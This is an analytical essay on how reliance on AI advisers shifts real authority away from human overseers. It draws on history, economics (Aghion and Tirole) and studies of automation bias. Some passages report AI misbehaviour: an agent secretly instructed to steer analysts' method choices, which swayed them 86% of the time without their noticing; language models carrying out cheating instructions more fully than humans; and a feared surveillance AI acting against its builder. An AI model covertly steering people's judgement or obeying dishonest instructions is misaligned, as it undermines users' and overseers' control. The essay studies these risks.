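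The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri in AD 26 and never returned to Rome. He left much of the government to Sejanus, who commanded the imperial guard. Sejanus's soldiers carried many of the emperor's letters, which gave him a good deal of control over what Tiberius heard and who could reach him. Tiberius kept all his powers, including the power to order executions, but Sejanus influenced whom he suspected. This is an extreme form of agenda control, because it covers what the ruler believes about the world as well as the options he is given.

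Harari thinks software could take Sejanus's place. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*, he describes how subordinates isolate and control rulers, and how AI could turn rulers into puppets in a similar way. The online summary *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari* describes a "dictator's dilemma", in which a dictator who cannot trust his subordinates must either keep depending on them or hand power to a machine. The machine may look safer because it has no family ties in the army and no ambition to replace him. Harari has called this kind of takeover "far, far more likely" than a robot rebellion. He thinks all it still requires is that the people at the top trust the algorithm enough.

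Part of the comparison with Sejanus fits modern leaders very well. Sejanus had to isolate the emperor by getting him onto an island and putting soldiers on the road, whereas a modern leader isolates herself. Her office receives far more material than she could read, so something has to reduce it to two pages. Whatever writes that summary gains, by being useful, some of Sejanus's power from the start.

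The difficulty, as with the conquistadors in *Genesis*, is motive, because a puppet normally has someone controlling it. There are three possibilities. The software might have acquired aims that its makers did not intend. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future* reports Harari's worry that a powerful surveillance system might sometimes act against the autocrat who built it. Or there might be a human Sejanus, perhaps the official who decides which reports the system reads or the company that trained it, in which case the ruler is a puppet in the traditional sense. It is also possible that nobody is trying to control the ruler. A system might leave out reports of local famine because they resemble routine complaints, without any aim of gaining power, and the ruler would still make decisions about grain based on what it left out. He would be a proxy without being anyone's puppet,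 and *Nexus* is less persuasive about this case because nobody is trying to win his favour.

In AD 31 Tiberius turned on Sejanus, who was dead within a day of the emperor's letter reaching the Senate. The ancient historian Josephus credits a warning from Antonia, the widow of Tiberius's brother, who got a letter past the guards. Tiberius had kept his formal authority, and one independent source was enough to restore his actual power. So we should ask whether a leader with an AI adviser also has an independent source. A second AI system may not be independent if it comes from the same company or relies on the same reports. Her ministers may not be either, if they prepare for meetings with the same software.

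This helps to test Harari's claim that autocracies are more exposed. A democratic leader who believes a false briefing is likely to be corrected by the opposition, the courts or the newspapers, whereas a dictator has usually silenced them. But the advantage lasts only as long as those bodies investigate independently, so Hartzog and Silbey's argument bears on Harari's. Paranoia may also protect a dictator to some extent. Trust, Harari's missing ingredient, is what a paranoid ruler lacks most, and if he suspects his generals, he has reason to suspect the engineers who built his software.

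Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, complains that Harari's alarm about AI rests on "shallow scholarship". The example of one Roman emperor certainly can't show how often rulers come under the control of the people who inform them. But Aghion and Tirole derived much the same transfer of power from unequal information in ordinary firms, so the case for this mechanism doesn't depend on the Roman example.

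### Executives who approve what they do not understand

Company executives also rely on summaries. Faisal Hoque, an entrepreneur who writes about management, and other contributors to a 2026 forum in The European Business Review argue that approving a recommendation without understanding it is theatre. Hoque cites how doctors at the health insurer Cigna approved refusals of claims. Someone who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one would approve either, so her approval serves only to reassure customers, regulators or the board.

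That is a good description of nominal control, but requiring "comprehension" is too strict. A chief executive signs accounts she could not have prepared and approves bridges she could not have designed. Nobody calls this theatre, because she has other grounds for confidence. The auditor and the engineer could lose their licences, she can question them, and others in their professions can check their work. She needs to understand why she should trust the result and what would make it wrong. The real problem is that an executive who approves an AI system's recommendation often has neither comprehension nor a substitute for it. An organisation could supply the substitute, for instance by paying someone to test the system on past decisions.

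The most striking figures on how common such executives are come from a survey of 200 UK leaders by Confluent, a company that sells software for moving data between systems, including AI systems. 62% said that they use AI for most decisions, and 46% said that they rely on it more than on their colleagues. Even if the sample had been perfectly random, each figure could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction. Confluent also benefits if companies believe that their competitors already rely on AI.

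The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Under this wording, an executive who makes up her mind and then has a chatbot tidy the memo has used AI for the decision, as has one who forwards a chatbot's recommendation unread, but only the second is a proxy. The 46% figure is more interesting, because a colleague can object and may know things that nobody has typed into a system. It is more relevant to Hartzog and Silbey's claim about isolation than their own figures on workslop are. But it does not separate relying on AI more than on colleagues to check a spreadsheet, which is sensible, from doing so to decide whether to close a factory, which might not be.

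The surveys that Hartzog and Silbey cite cover workers' reports of their own effort and their opinions of each other's output, which are little evidence of who decides at the top of a company. It would be more useful for someone with no commercial interest in the results to survey leaders on how often AI had changed their minds and how often they had rejected its recommendations.

Other writers on leadership are more optimistic. They argue that AI gives leaders more options and exposes weak leaders without displacing good ones. Someone planning to close a factory can ask for six alternatives in a minute, including some that her staff would have been too cautious to raise. Once every manager can produce a competent analysis, they can distinguish themselves only by choosing well and explaining the choice to the people it affects, so a manager whose one skill was commissioning reports will struggle.

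The first half of this is right but incomplete. Six options are better than two, and the benefits officer would have welcomed a third. But the leader still sees only the options the system produced, and a long list may make her less likely to ask what is missing.

The claim about exposure is harder to believe. A weak leader who signs good recommendations gets good results, so she will at first look like a strong leader who examined the same recommendations and agreed. She may even look better, because she is faster. Her weakness will show only when the system makes a serious mistake, and by then she may have been promoted for her record. The claim could also become true by definition, if any leader who starts to defer is judged never to have been a good one. That would blame character for what may be due to workload, or to a board that questions leaders only when they overrule the software.

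Today's good leaders are also an unusual group to generalise from, since nearly all of them learned to make decisions before they had AI systems to consult. They may well keep their judgement while using AI every day. Their successors will have had far less practice deciding without it, unless companies accept the expense of letting junior managers make decisions that software could have made, including some mistakes it could have prevented.

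## Is delegation a loss if the machine judges better?

If a machine judges better than the person who would otherwise decide, refusing to delegate needs a justification. When a company lets junior managers learn by making avoidable mistakes, its customers bear some of the harm. In a hospital or a court, the harm would fall on patients and defendants, who might reasonably prefer the software. The evidence for delegating predates the field of AI and goes back to studies of parole prediction in the 1920s.

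### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple statistical rules had predicted the same things, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies of health and behaviour and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and that the experts' experience did not close the gap. Depending on the analysis, the statistical method was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%.

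*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) argues that rules win "almost by definition" when there are few possible outcomes, the facts are machine-readable, and success is measured by average performance. Suppose 1,000 parolees have identical records and 300 of them will reoffend. A rule that predicts "will not reoffend" for everyone is right 700 times. If an expert with only the same records changes 100 of those predictions, she will get roughly 30 of them right instead of 70, and the total will fall to about 660. She improves on the rule only if more than half of her changes are correct, which requires knowing something the records leave out.

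Meehl gave an example of such knowledge. A formula may correctly predict that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But experts tend to see too many such exceptions. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula generally did worse than the formula alone.

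Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) made a similar comparison for bail in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they made use of the fact that some judges are much more lenient than others with similar defendants. Their simulation suggested that an algorithm could cut crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. These figures are estimates, since no court tried the algorithm.

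Judges also disagree with each other. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a study in which 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was seven years, but two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average. A fixed formula would always give the same sentence for the same case, although that sentence could be unfair.

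More recent comparisons involve language models. Hirotaka Takita and colleagues (2025) pooled 83 studies of medical diagnosis and found no significant difference between generative AI and non-expert doctors, but expert doctors did better than the AI. The studies date from mid-2024 or earlier, so they probably understate what later models can do.

### Human, machine and both together

Most institutions hope to avoid choosing between human and machine judgement by combining them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined how well such combinations performed in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

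This held for decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. On tasks such as writing or making images, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could have been due to chance. Results also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In an experiment with the same design that used pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

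Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The figures below are differences in standard deviations, which put results from different tests on a common scale. A difference of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
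|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So newer AI has not changed the pattern, though there was some reason to expect it would. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss in the studies from 2022–23 alone. In the 2026 analysis, AI alone clearly beat people alone on decision tasks, while the two were about equal on creative ones. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the job, which hardly any of the earlier experiments had tried.

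The result in the second row of the table is less certain than the one in the first. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis also tested the AI by itself. The "better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because the researchers pick the winner after seeing the scores, whereas a hospital has to choose beforehand and may choose wrongly. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

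Even so, the results weaken the argument that human approval improves accuracy. If the benefits officer is less accurate than her software, her corrections will probably make the agency's decisions worse on average, even if she doesn't defer to it too much, and the agency would get more claims right without her.

That conclusion assumes that accuracy in each case is the right measure, which may not be true when many institutions use the same system. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, cite the risk of "algorithmic monoculture", in which an algorithm improves each decision-maker's accuracy but leaves society worse off. For instance, ten employers with different biases may each make more mistakes than one good algorithm would, but an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects could still be hired by one of the other nine. If all ten use the algorithm,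 an applicant it wrongly rejects may be turned down by every employer.

### Choices between values

According to the bail study, a city could use better prediction to reduce crime, jail fewer people or do some of each. More accurate prediction makes the gain larger but does not determine how to divide it, because that depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have turned up in court.

Systems that look purely technical can involve similar choices. Hatipoğlu's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* describes a British algorithm that flagged about 200,000 housing benefit claims for review. Two-thirds of the claims it rated high-risk were legitimate. That could still be a better rate than checking claims at random, but officials have to decide whether investigating two honest households for every dubious one is acceptable. A perfect predictor would spare the honest households,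 so accuracy reduces some of these conflicts, but the bail judge would still have to decide how many months in jail are justified to prevent one missed court date.

"Values laundering" happens when an institution presents a contested choice of this kind as a technical result. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives cost-benefit analysis as a place where such choices are hidden. Suppose a safety rule would cost $300 million now and prevent 100 deaths in 50 years' time. An agency's AI system values each life at $10 million, which makes the benefit $1 billion. It then discounts that sum, because future benefits are usually counted for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the benefit is worth $372 million today and the rule passes, but at 3% it is worth $228 million and the rule fails. If the system valued each life at $14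 million, the rule would pass at 3% as well.

If the screen shows only "costs exceed benefits", the official who rejects the rule will think she is accepting arithmetic. She is also accepting a view about how much future lives count, which she may never have considered. That view, expressed in the discount rate, is contested. US government guidance recommended rates of 3% and 7% in 2003 and 2% in 2023, and in 2025 a new administration ordered a return to the 2003 guidance. A system could pick up the 3% rate from old analyses in its training data without anyone meaning to hide the choice.

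Good explanations from the system would stop the laundering. Its output could include the rate and show how the answer changes under other rates, as Caputo recommends, but somebody would still have to choose the rate. Human experts can launder values too, and Caputo notes that critics have accused scientific advisers of doing so.

Rubel, Castro and Pham call it "laundering one's agency" when people use an algorithm to distance themselves from morally suspect actions. Such laundering can also hide who made a choice, as when the company in Moor's example blamed its computer for the layoffs.

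### Reasons owed to the person affected

In 2016, Arkansas decided to use an algorithm instead of nurses to assess how much care disabled residents needed at home. According to *The Automated Administrative State*, nearly half of the recipients were left worse off. Officials admitted they did not know how the system worked, and its authors and vendors could not or would not explain it. A federal court stopped the state from using the algorithm.

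This system made errors, but accuracy alone would not have been enough. Even if every cut had been correct, a recipient who lost hours of care would have had no way to know that or to contest the cut.

Better AI could come closer to answering this objection than any of the others. Caputo imagines a letter explaining to a disability claimant which medical evidence fell short, what jobs the agency thinks she could do and what she would need to supply on appeal. Agencies now often send a form letter that explains almost nothing. The reasons in the new letter would have to be the ones that produced the decision, but language models can write plausible reasons that played no part in it. People can do this too, and an official who refuses a claim may not know what swayed her.

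### The threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher raised a political objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his word for government that relies on algorithms to structure and make its decisions. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand them and take part in making them. Algorithms too complex to follow make both harder, so a government may lose legitimacy by adopting them even if its decisions improve.

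Danaher compared this with rule by experts. The philosopher David Estlund had replied to experts who claim the right to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and one can object to rule by machines in the same way. Danaher doubted that societies could or should simply resist algorithms, but also doubted that remedies such as human review would do enough.

A well-explained system would meet half of the objection, because people could understand its decisions, but they would still have no part in making them. The remaining half may also count against ordinary government, since citizens take no part in most of what a tax office or a food inspector decides now. The legislature they elect gives these bodies their powers and can take them back, and it could authorise an AI system in the same way.

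At present, legislatures do not usually vote on whether to adopt such systems. Mulligan and Bamberger's *Procurement as Policy* points out that US agencies buy machine-learning systems much as they buy other goods, so the public has little say in their design and may not know about them. The remedy is for legislatures to vote on these systems, because greater accuracy would not give the public a say. But a legislature can use its power to withdraw a system only while somebody can still tell whether it works well, so Kissinger's fear about lost skills applies here too.

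### Is there a duty to judge for oneself?

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka (2026) argues that a person facing life in prison is owed a decision by someone who appreciates what it means for that particular life and takes responsibility for it. She connects this to "recognition respect", the respect owed to someone simply as a person. An AI system cannot give this respect, and neither can a judge who only reads out the system's conclusion. Susienka grants that the AI might reach the same conclusions as human experts, so no improvement in AI would remove her objection.

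Her claim that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case" is weak. A patient choosing between operations with survival rates of 90% and 60% has good reason to care about the figures, even though she will have only one operation. A doctor judging the patient's case would also draw on earlier patients. The claim about responsibility does not depend on this claim about probability.

Susienka may also be comparing AI with a better judge than most defendants meet. A judge with a long list of cases and a few minutes for each bail hearing may not bear much moral weight either. If the judge is also less accurate than the AI, some defendants would surely accept less recognition for a better chance of going home. If there is a right to a human decision, perhaps the person affected should be able to waive it.

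Philosophers debated similar questions before AI made them pressing. Alison Hills (2009) held that someone who merely accepts a correct moral verdict from another person may know what is right without understanding why. A judge who did this could not explain the sentence or tell when a new case called for a different one. David Enoch (2014) defended deferring to others on moral questions. He imagined having a friend who judges more reliably than he does whether wars are justified. If he relied on his own judgement instead, other people would face a greater risk of suffering in an unjust war so that he could think for himself, which seems self-indulgent.

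Enoch's argument is strong whenever there is good evidence that the adviser is more reliable. His friend has a track record, because Enoch keeps coming to agree with the friend's view later. An AI system might build a similar record on moral questions, but it would be hard to know whether people had come to agree with it because it was right or because it had persuaded them.

The duty also varies with the role. A doctor's main duty is to the patient's health, so a doctor who prefers her own diagnosis to a machine's better one fails in that duty, as Kissinger's remark about negligence suggests. She still has to find out what the patient wants from treatment. A judge does more than predict, because a sentence condemns someone in the community's name. Susienka adds that judges who apply a law case by case keep open the question of whether the law is good.

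The duty to judge for oneself is clearest for citizens. If an AI could predict everyone's vote perfectly, a country could skip its elections and get the same government, but its people would no longer have chosen it. The prediction's accuracy doesn't make up for that, because people vote to choose a government rather than to guess a result that someone else could guess better.

### Could AI make government more accountable?

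Caputo replies to much of this that government is already hard to hold to account. US regulators took three years to change one number, the standard for fine particles in the air. They received 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Few citizens could follow that, and courts mostly check an agency's procedure because they cannot assess the science.

Caputo argues that AI could help if it were open to inspection and aligned, meaning that it pursued the goals the law sets. A legislator could ask which assumptions a regulation depends on and get an answer in minutes. Correcting a shared system changes every later decision, whereas correcting one biased claims examiner on appeal does little for other claimants. Auditors can also run such a system on thousands of test cases, which they couldn't do with an official. Caputo would have agencies keep a file on each system's purpose, tests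 and changes, and courts defer to an agency only if it had audited its system properly.

This is a good reply to the complaint that AI is opaque, since human officials are opaque too. But much of it depends on methods that don't yet work reliably, as Caputo admits. He also says he would be proved wrong if the cost of auditing grew as fast as the systems' complexity, because his scheme would then become another layer of paperwork. A shared system spreads mistakes as widely as corrections, and agencies may have the wrong incentives. *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* argues that US administrative law sometimes rewards agencies for using opaque tools. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, adds that the software officials must use also shapes the record that courts later see. US agencies have already reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

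Caputo would let AI help decide routine claims, but on conflicts of value, such as how to weigh privacy against security, he wants it only to set out the options. His examples of routine work include benefits claims, however. The claim from the woman who moved in with her sick sister would arrive like any other, and somebody would have to notice that it raises a question the rules do not settle. If the software also sorts the claims, it may decide that question before any official sees hers.

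## Why do people defer to a system they are meant to check?

Officials often approve a system's recommendation with little checking, and they may have good reason to. Checking takes effort, and when the system is usually right, most checks don't change the decision. But an official may also accept an answer that a moment's thought would have shown to be wrong, or she may prefer not to know what she is approving. Someone watching her work can't tell which of these is happening.

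Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. People either follow a bad recommendation despite evidence against it or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Calling either error a bias requires a standard for how much checking would have been enough, which economics can provide.

### How much checking is worth the effort?

Aghion and Tirole, who distinguished formal from real authority, also worked out how hard an overseer should check. In their model, an overseer and an adviser both investigate a set of possible projects. The overseer learns the facts with probability E and the adviser with probability e. If the overseer learns them, she picks the project that is best for her, which is worth B. If only the adviser learns them, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, since she cannot do better by guessing. If neither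 learns them, no project goes ahead and she gets nothing.

The parameter α measures how far their interests agree. The adviser's favourite project is worth αB to her on average. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, one of them is worthless to her, and α is the probability that she and the adviser prefer the same one. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

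where g(E) is what the effort costs her. Learning the facts gets her B, but without them she would still have got αeB on average by relying on the adviser. So she increases her effort until the extra gain, (1 − αe)B, equals the cost of a little more effort. The paper doesn't fix a particular cost function. If B is 1 and the cost is E²/2, she chooses E = 1 − αe.

Suppose α is 0.9, so that their interests mostly agree, and a much better adviser replaces a mediocre one.

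| | Adviser learns the facts half the time (e = 0.5) | Adviser nearly always learns them (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer learns the facts and decides, E | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| Adviser in effect decides, (1 − E)e | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Neither learns the facts | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Overseer approves a project worthless to her | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Overseer's payoff after the cost of effort | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The adviser's real authority rises from about 0.23 to 0.81, although the overseer's formal powers stay the same. The rise is so steep because the better adviser has something to recommend more often and the overseer looks less often. With this cost function, the adviser's real authority equals αe², so it grows with the square of his knowledge.

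The overseer is right to check less when her adviser improves. Her payoff with the better adviser is 0.87, and it would fall to 0.78 if she kept checking as hard as before. Although she approves more than three times as many worthless projects, there are far fewer occasions when nobody knows what to do. Counting only her bad approvals would make her sensible response to better advice look like carelessness.

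Overload has a similar effect. In the paper's version with several advisers, the overseer's burden depends on her total effort, so she has to divide her attention among them. With ten advisers who each learn the facts half the time, her chance of learning the facts about any one project falls from 0.55 to 0.055. Urgency also makes her more likely to defer. In another version, she decides how long to investigate a proposal before giving up and approving it, and she gives up sooner when the project will soon be obsolete. If her interests are close enough to the adviser's, she approves without investigating.

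One part of the model doesn't apply to software. A human adviser works harder when his superior is less likely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always overload its managers somewhat, because subordinates show more initiative when their manager is too busy to interfere. Software has no motivation to lose when someone overrules it, so an agency that gives an officer 400 recommendations a day saves on wages but gets no extra initiative from the software.

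### When sensible deference goes wrong

The overseer in the model knows how well informed her adviser is and how far their interests agree, but a real official has to guess. Suppose she believes that α is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, and the adviser nearly always learns the facts. She will choose E = 0.145, as in the table, and approve a worthless project 41% of the time. If she knew the true figure, she would check much harder (E of about 0.53) and make that mistake 23% of the time. Her choice is reasonable given her belief, but she is unlikely to discover that the belief is false because she has almost stopped checking, which is the main way to find out.

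With software, α need not involve motives. A system that predicts what past officers would have decided may draw on extensive data about them, but if they were unfair to some claimants, its recommendations will still differ from what the law requires of the present officer.

The model also includes only the overseer's own gains and losses. Suppose a wrong refusal harms a benefits officer a fifth as much as it harms the claimant. Her stake, B, is then 0.2 instead of 1, and with the better adviser her chance of learning the facts falls from 0.145 to 0.029. The claimant would want her to check five times as hard. But she has judged her own interests correctly and doesn't have automation bias, so teaching her about it wouldn't help.

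Even an uninformed overseer has some power. Aghion and Tirole note in passing that if some projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve any project until the adviser has ruled those out. But this works only if she can verify what he shows her, and she may not be able to verify a language model's fluent explanation.

### Wrong answers that are easy to check

On this account, people should check most when checking takes little effort. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested something close to this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). The study introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, instead of using intuition or deliberate thought.

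Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, which anyone can confirm by adding the two prices, but many people immediately answer ten. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or a wrong one.

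Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, people with access to it were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed about four in five of its wrong answers. Access also made people more confident, even when it led them into errors. In a later experiment, paying people for each correct answer and telling them how they were doing improved their performance, but wrong answers from the chatbot still made them less accurate.

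This looks more like a mistake than the overseer's choice does, because a few seconds of arithmetic would have exposed the wrong answers. Still, not everyone who deferred was necessarily irrational. People who had found chatbots reliable at small sums had no reason to expect sabotage, and little depended on the answers. Their confidence is harder to excuse, because an overseer who saves effort by trusting her adviser should know that she hasn't checked the answer.

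In a second group of experiments, people could always say that they didn't know the answer. Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro put difficult questions to 3,132 people across five experiments, according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*. Participants were much less likely to say they didn't know when they saw an AI suggestion, which was deliberately wrong. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

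The suggestions were always wrong, so the fall in accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary AI advice, which is often right. The disappearance of "I don't know" matters more for people who approve decisions. In the household case, the file may not yet contain enough information to tell whether the woman and her sick sister live as one household. An officer who would have realised this alone and telephoned the claimant may not do so after seeing an answer on the screen.

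### Experts and a hidden preference

Those participants were solving puzzles and answering questions outside their own work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic studied people doing professional work. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what. The analysts had to recommend whether a fictional farmers' cooperative should expand or end an advice programme for farms. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

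The task included four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives the example of whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. For each choice, the researchers tossed a coin to pick an option and secretly instructed the agent to favour it. The agent had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it.

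The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin toss decided which option the agent favoured, so without any influence the figure would have been about 50%. Across the four choices, it ranged from 81%, for which farms to include, to 92%, for the measure of productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

Some analysts had stated a preference before they heard the agent's arguments. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. So the result isn't explained only by analysts who had no opinion and let the agent choose.

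It is less clear that the analysts made a mistake, since both options were defensible and it is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing a good argument. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites the trial when warning that people may rubber-stamp the proposals of AI agents. But rubber-stamping means approving something without examining it, and these analysts typically spent 65 minutes on the task. Many of them may have examined the arguments properly and found them convincing. However, because they heard a prepared case for only one side, which is agenda control exercised through arguments, they would probably have been convinced of the opposite if the coin had landed the other way.

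The analysts also seem to have noticed little of the agent's influence. Mediafax reports that 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one of their later explanations, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Of those who answered a final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, but according to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others. A supervisor could therefore not have relied on these analysts' answers, however sincere, about whether they had made the decision themselves.

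Something similar happens without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment that gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, were swayed by the prices as much as students were. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement. Expertise may make this influence harder to see, because an expert can always give a respectable reason for her decision.

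The agent had much less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of the analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. TecnoAndroid reports that this effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between participants (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-tailed, which makes them easier to pass. The influence was probably weaker because the analysts now had a number to compare with a threshold, since the programme had to raise productivity by 3–4%. In Moor's terms, the final recommendation had a clearer standard than the choices of method, whose standards were fuzzy. But those earlier choices could change the number, so the agent could influence the recommendation without arguing for it.

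The researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences, so a normal assistant would probably have less influence. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* also notes that they used only one task. But the experiment may understate the danger, because its coin tosses pushed analysts in different directions and their leanings would roughly cancel out across the group. A commercial model with a slight preference for one method would push all its users the same way.

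Serious errors of method were more common among analysts who worked without an AI agent: six of those 11 made them, compared with three of the 50 who used one. The analysts without an agent had chosen to work that way and were less experienced on average, so the comparison doesn't show that AI prevented the errors. Still, using an agent may improve an analyst's work while reducing the analyst's control over it.

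### Overload, haste and habit

The analysts in the trial had one agent and one problem, but some workplaces already have far more AI output than anyone can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. They estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic isn't a typical workplace, because it sells AI and adopts it unusually early. But an employee there who reads only some of the output is behaving as the model predicts an overloaded superior would.

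Reviewers also face pressure to read even less of an AI agent's work, because checking it carefully makes them the visible cause of delay. Pistillo and colleagues note that agent sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

People sometimes follow wrong AI advice even when they are not short of time. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice and with and without time pressure. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the errors worse, since the experts moved further towards the bad advice. With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency.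 Shaw and Nave also tried a time limit on their puzzles, which made people less accurate in general. Correct answers from the chatbot made up for some of the loss, but people followed wrong answers with or without the limit.

If people defer only partly because they are rushed, giving them more time would solve only part of the problem. In the pathology study, people formed their own estimates before they saw the AI's. An officer who reads the recommendation first has no earlier estimate to compare with her decision, so nobody can count how often the recommendation has led her away from a right answer.

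Habit may matter more than time pressure. A Drexel University professor, whose argument is summarised by Inc. Russia, points out that a system can work reliably for months, and its users learn that checking rarely changes the result. The benefits officer would find about two errors a day in the 42 files she has time to read properly, which is enough to keep her looking. If her system were right 99.9% of the time, she would find one about every 24 working days. She would need unusual discipline to read each of the thousand or so files in between as though it might be wrong.

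Aghion and Tirole's overseer would also check less in this situation, and on average she would be right to. But an officer can't tell from a 99.9% accuracy record how serious the remaining errors are. They might refuse someone a late payment or leave a family without food.

Skill doesn't reliably protect people either. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional mammography readers examined cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool. They may have looked less carefully wherever the computer had marked nothing, which would be the second form of automation bias. Six people is a very small group, and the tool was much older than current AI, but the result gives some reason to doubt that appointing better checkers would solve the problem.

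### Delegating to avoid responsibility

People sometimes delegate because they would rather not be the one who decided. In the explanations so far, the overseer wants the right answer but either saves effort in looking for it or doesn't notice that she hasn't found it. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied the wish to avoid deciding in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

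In the main task, people rolled a die and reported the result, and they earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. Others had a machine report for them. About 75% were honest when they had to give the machine explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a three, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they just set a goal by moving a dial between accuracy and profit. People also cheated more when they controlled the machine by choosing the data it would learn from.

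The money and the opportunity to lie were much the same in each case. The main difference was how specific people's instructions had to be. Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the lie without having to write it down, as she would with "if I roll a three, report a six", and can think of herself as having expressed a preference. The effect also appeared when participants had to use the machine, so it didn't depend on dishonest people choosing to delegate.

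These experiments are about giving instructions, so they bear more directly on the benefits officer's superiors than on the officer, who receives recommendations. A minister who tells an agency's system to cut overpayments by 10% doesn't have to say which honest claimants should lose money. If the system then refuses people who can't find their paperwork, the minister can regret the outcome without having ordered it. The officer may take similar comfort from the fact that the recommendation was made before she opened the file. But this is an extrapolation, because the studies didn't test people in her position and she doesn't keep the money saved.

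Who receives the instruction also matters. The researchers had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out instructions to cheat fully. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. A human subordinate who receives an improper order may refuse it or ask for it in writing, and either response makes it harder for the superior to pretend that nobody made a decision.

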